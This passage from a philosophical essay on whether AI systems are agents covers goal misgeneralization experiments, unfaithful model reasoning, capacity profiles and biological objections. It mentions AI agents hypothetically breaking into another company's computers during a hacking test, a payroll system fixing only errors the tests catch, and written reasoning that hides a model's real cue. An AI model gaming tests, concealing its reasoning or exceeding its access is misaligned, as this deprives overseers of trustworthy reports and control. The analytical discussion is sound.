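Suppose we have always predicted a system's behaviour correctly by assuming it has a certain goal. None of the situations we have seen involved human extinction, so Shah asks why we should trust the same method in a situation that does. Calling the system an agent doesn't answer his question if we only mean that the method has worked so far. Shah thinks we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce, or how similar systems have changed over time.

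The post's author replied that we can look for a goal-based description that also works in new situations. We would need further assumptions about the system to explain why the description works there, but the intentional stance could still help us identify what we are trying to explain. Shah agreed. He had already accepted the stance as an account of people's concept of agency, and objected only to using it as the foundation for arguments about risk.

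Predicting an AI system's behaviour from the goal it seems to have can fail, as an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published in 2022, shows. A program learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. During training, an observer could have predicted its behaviour equally well by assuming that it wanted the coin or that it wanted to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the end.

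Dennett can say that the observer was wrong about the program's goal, because a real pattern has to hold beyond the data she has already seen, but that doesn't help her discover the mistake in advance. We face the same problem with animals, since a dog that sits on command in the kitchen may not do so in the park. But we have watched many dogs in many places, and we know much less about how a new AI system will behave outside its tests.

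### What evidence from inside a network adds

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong proposes studying the architecture of AI systems, as well as their behaviour, to investigate whether they can act. A small network that steers a mouse through mazes illustrates what studying architecture could add. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

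In 2023, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network, each a grid of internal signals, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these signals, they could partly control where the mouse went without moving the cheese. This is better evidence than a correlation between the signals and the cheese, because it shows the network uses the signals to steer. It also provides some of what Shah asked for. If the mouse goes to the cheese because the network tracks the cheese's location, we have a reason to expect it to do so in some mazes it has never seen.

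In the payroll case, researchers could look for an internal state that distinguishes changes that affect someone's pay from changes that only affect the tests. If altering this state stopped the system from fixing errors that the tests don't detect, the sentence about underpaid employees would seem to be more than a figure of speech. Such a state would be much harder to find than one for cheese, because correct pay, unlike the cheese, has no location in a maze. Researchers could also miss a goal that the network represents in a way they didn't think to look for.

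The reasoning a language model writes before it answers is a different kind of evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. The written reasoning may still help predict what a model does next, since the model uses it as input. But researchers have to check it against behaviour, as they would with a person's account of her own motives.

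Evidence from inside a network can't settle every dispute about its agency. The maze network may have an internal goal, but its designers chose the reward that produced the goal, so an organisational theorist can still deny that it is the network's own.

### Inferring a motive from records

Sometimes people have to infer a system's goal from records of what it did. Suppose AI agents break into another company's computers during a test of their hacking abilities. Investigators would want to know whether the agents were trying to steal the test's answers or to understand how its scoring worked.

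Investigators can choose between two such motives by asking what evidence each would leave in the records. If the agents wanted the answers, they should have searched for them and used any they found. If they wanted to understand the scoring, they should have examined the scoring program even when it contained no answers. Detectives use the same method to work out what a burglar was after.

Even if the records fit one motive much better, the investigators should say only that it seems to have been the main one. Records of a past event can't show what the agents would have done if the answers had been somewhere else. Written reasoning can also mislead, as Turpin and colleagues found. To test the conclusion, researchers could repeat the situation in a simulation and put the answers and the scoring program in different places.

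A motive inferred in this way could be a real pattern in what the agents did. Someone who thinks machines have no goals of their own can instead read the conclusion as a claim about what training led the agents to do. People who held either view would predict the same results from the simulation.

### A profile of capacities

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a different degree. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room, checks for dust, and turns itself on and off. The table also includes the payroll system.

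| Capacity | Robot vacuum | Payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings, its own state and its options | A map and the level of dust | Files, notes and possible commands |
| Having goals and using resources to reach them | A clean floor | A rewritten program |
| Expecting some actions to turn out better than others | Very limited | Predicts which edits will work |
| Choosing and starting actions | Starts when there is dust | Selects commands |
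| Planning and checking its own progress | Very limited | Plans over days and runs tests |
| Learning when results differ from expectations | Updates its map | Updates its notes, though the model stays the same |
| Doing all this without outside control | Cleans an empty room | Works for hours without help |

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. They say the same of a sponge larva, which has no proper nervous system but can swim toward light, avoid some threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might drift along a similar path, but it doesn't use information or energy to get anywhere. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form of agency, because it responds to movement in a fixed way.

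Chai and Railton point out that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI systems, which can choose only plans and smaller goals along the way. Natural agents can also change their final goals. The profile lets us describe this difference without deciding whether AI systems are "really" agents. It also reveals the common mistake of seeing one capacity in a system and assuming it has the others. For example, a chatbot that writes a good holiday plan might be unable to notice that the second day has gone wrong.

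However, we can't use the list to define what it is to have a goal, because having goals is one of its items. Someone who thinks the vacuum cleaner's goal belongs to its makers will fill in the table differently. The last capacity also depends partly on people. If the engineer stops supervising the payroll system, it exercises more autonomy, though nothing about the system has changed. We could avoid this by asking how well the system would work without her, instead of how often she intervenes.

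Chai and Railton also claim that the seven capacities belong together, because in combination they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. This is plausible for animals, which have to find food and avoid danger with whatever capacities they have. It may be less true of AI systems, because engineers can improve one capacity without the others. If machines often have some of the capacities but not others, testing each one will be safer than relying on the word "agent".

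### Whether only cells can be agents

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think it unlikely that a machine could have even minimal agency of its own. In their view, only cells have it. Viruses don't, because they depend on a host cell to copy themselves, and an ecosystem contains agents without being one. They say a machine that seems to be an agent reflects the agency of the people who made it.

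Some researchers draw several distinctions between organisms and AI systems. Organisms keep themselves alive, come from earlier organisms, and act on their surroundings according to their own norms. Their functions depend on the particular materials they are made of, whereas the same software can run on different hardware. An AI system also couldn't maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware.

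Soto and Sonnenschein observe that only living things show agency in nature, but this is little help in deciding whether people could build something else that has it. Their point about materials is stronger for some functions than for others. A bacterium can't digest a simulated sugar, but a chess program can find the same move on two very different computers. To exclude machines on this ground, they need to show that steering toward a goal is more like digestion than like choosing a chess move.

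They also require an agent to anticipate outcomes and choose among options. It isn't obvious that a bacterium does this when it tumbles less often on its way toward sugar, and if it doesn't, some cells aren't agents by this standard. But if the bacterium qualifies, it is hard to see why an AI system that tries a code edit and keeps it only if the tests pass wouldn't.

Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether an AI system or its creator would decide if the system's actions had succeeded. In the payroll case, the company decides. But a company also decides whether its human programmers have done a good job, and they are still agents. Soto and Sonnenschein can reply that the programmers have other goals of their own, including staying alive. That distinguishes them from the payroll system, but the system could still be steering toward the goal it was given.

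The imagined break-in during a hacking test is a difficult case for the idea that a machine only reflects its makers' agency. The makers may have wanted their agents to do well on the test, but it doesn't follow that they wanted an attack on another company. Soto and Sonnenschein say that people are to blame for any harm that AI does. They could be right even if machines are agents. We can hold a man responsible when his dog bites someone, even though the dog is the one that acted.

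### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases a denial of agency on how language models produce text. At each step, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it has just written "The software is missing, so I will", and it gives "replace" a probability of 0.6, "search" 0.3 and "stop" 0.1. A random draw usually settles which word comes next, so the same request can lead to different results. Keshet argues that this variation may look like choice but isn't. The full argument is as follows:

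1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible.
2. To do this, it must have thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such thoughts nor this attitude to their actions.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

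Keshet explains what it is for a thought to mean something to the thinker by comparing a person with a thermometer. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to us.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about moral responsibility. A cat that kills a bird isn't morally responsible, and it may never regard its leap as its own action in Keshet's sense, but it was trying to catch the bird. So the argument leaves open whether a language model could be an agent in the broader sense.

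Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but a system can use randomness and still choose. Engineers can set a model to pick the most probable token every time, which removes the random draw without making the model any more or less of an agent. How the probabilities arise matters more. If the model gives "replace" the highest probability because it has compared the ways to get the payroll program working, the draw is only the last step in a longer process.

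Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling during training, and that models learn only statistical regularities in language. This is true of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text. But many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers or actions, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model trained this way to write software learns from whether its programs work, as well as from human text.

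This brings such a model closer to Dretske's bird, which avoids certain butterflies because eating one made it sick. A signal inside the network might come to control what the model does because it indicated that a program would fail. Dretske might still attribute the model's reasons to its developers because they chose what to reward, though he doesn't attribute the bird's reasons to evolution, which determined what makes the bird sick.

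Keshet rejects the appeal to Dennett because we can treat a system as if it has beliefs without those beliefs meaning anything to it. Dennett would deny that there is a further fact about whether the beliefs mean anything to the system. To make progress, Keshet needs a way to tell whether a state means something to a system without relying on the state's origin or the system's behaviour.

One of Keshet's examples does suggest a test. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and Keshet says the model can't reconcile the two. Researchers could show a model both passages, ask it to choose a rule, and see whether it follows that rule later, when breaking it would make a task easier. In the payroll case, the notes might include an instruction not to change the tax calculations without asking. If the system followed this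 instruction on the third day, when a change would have saved it hours of work, Keshet could still say it had made no commitment, but the engineer would have learned something about how it pursues its goal.
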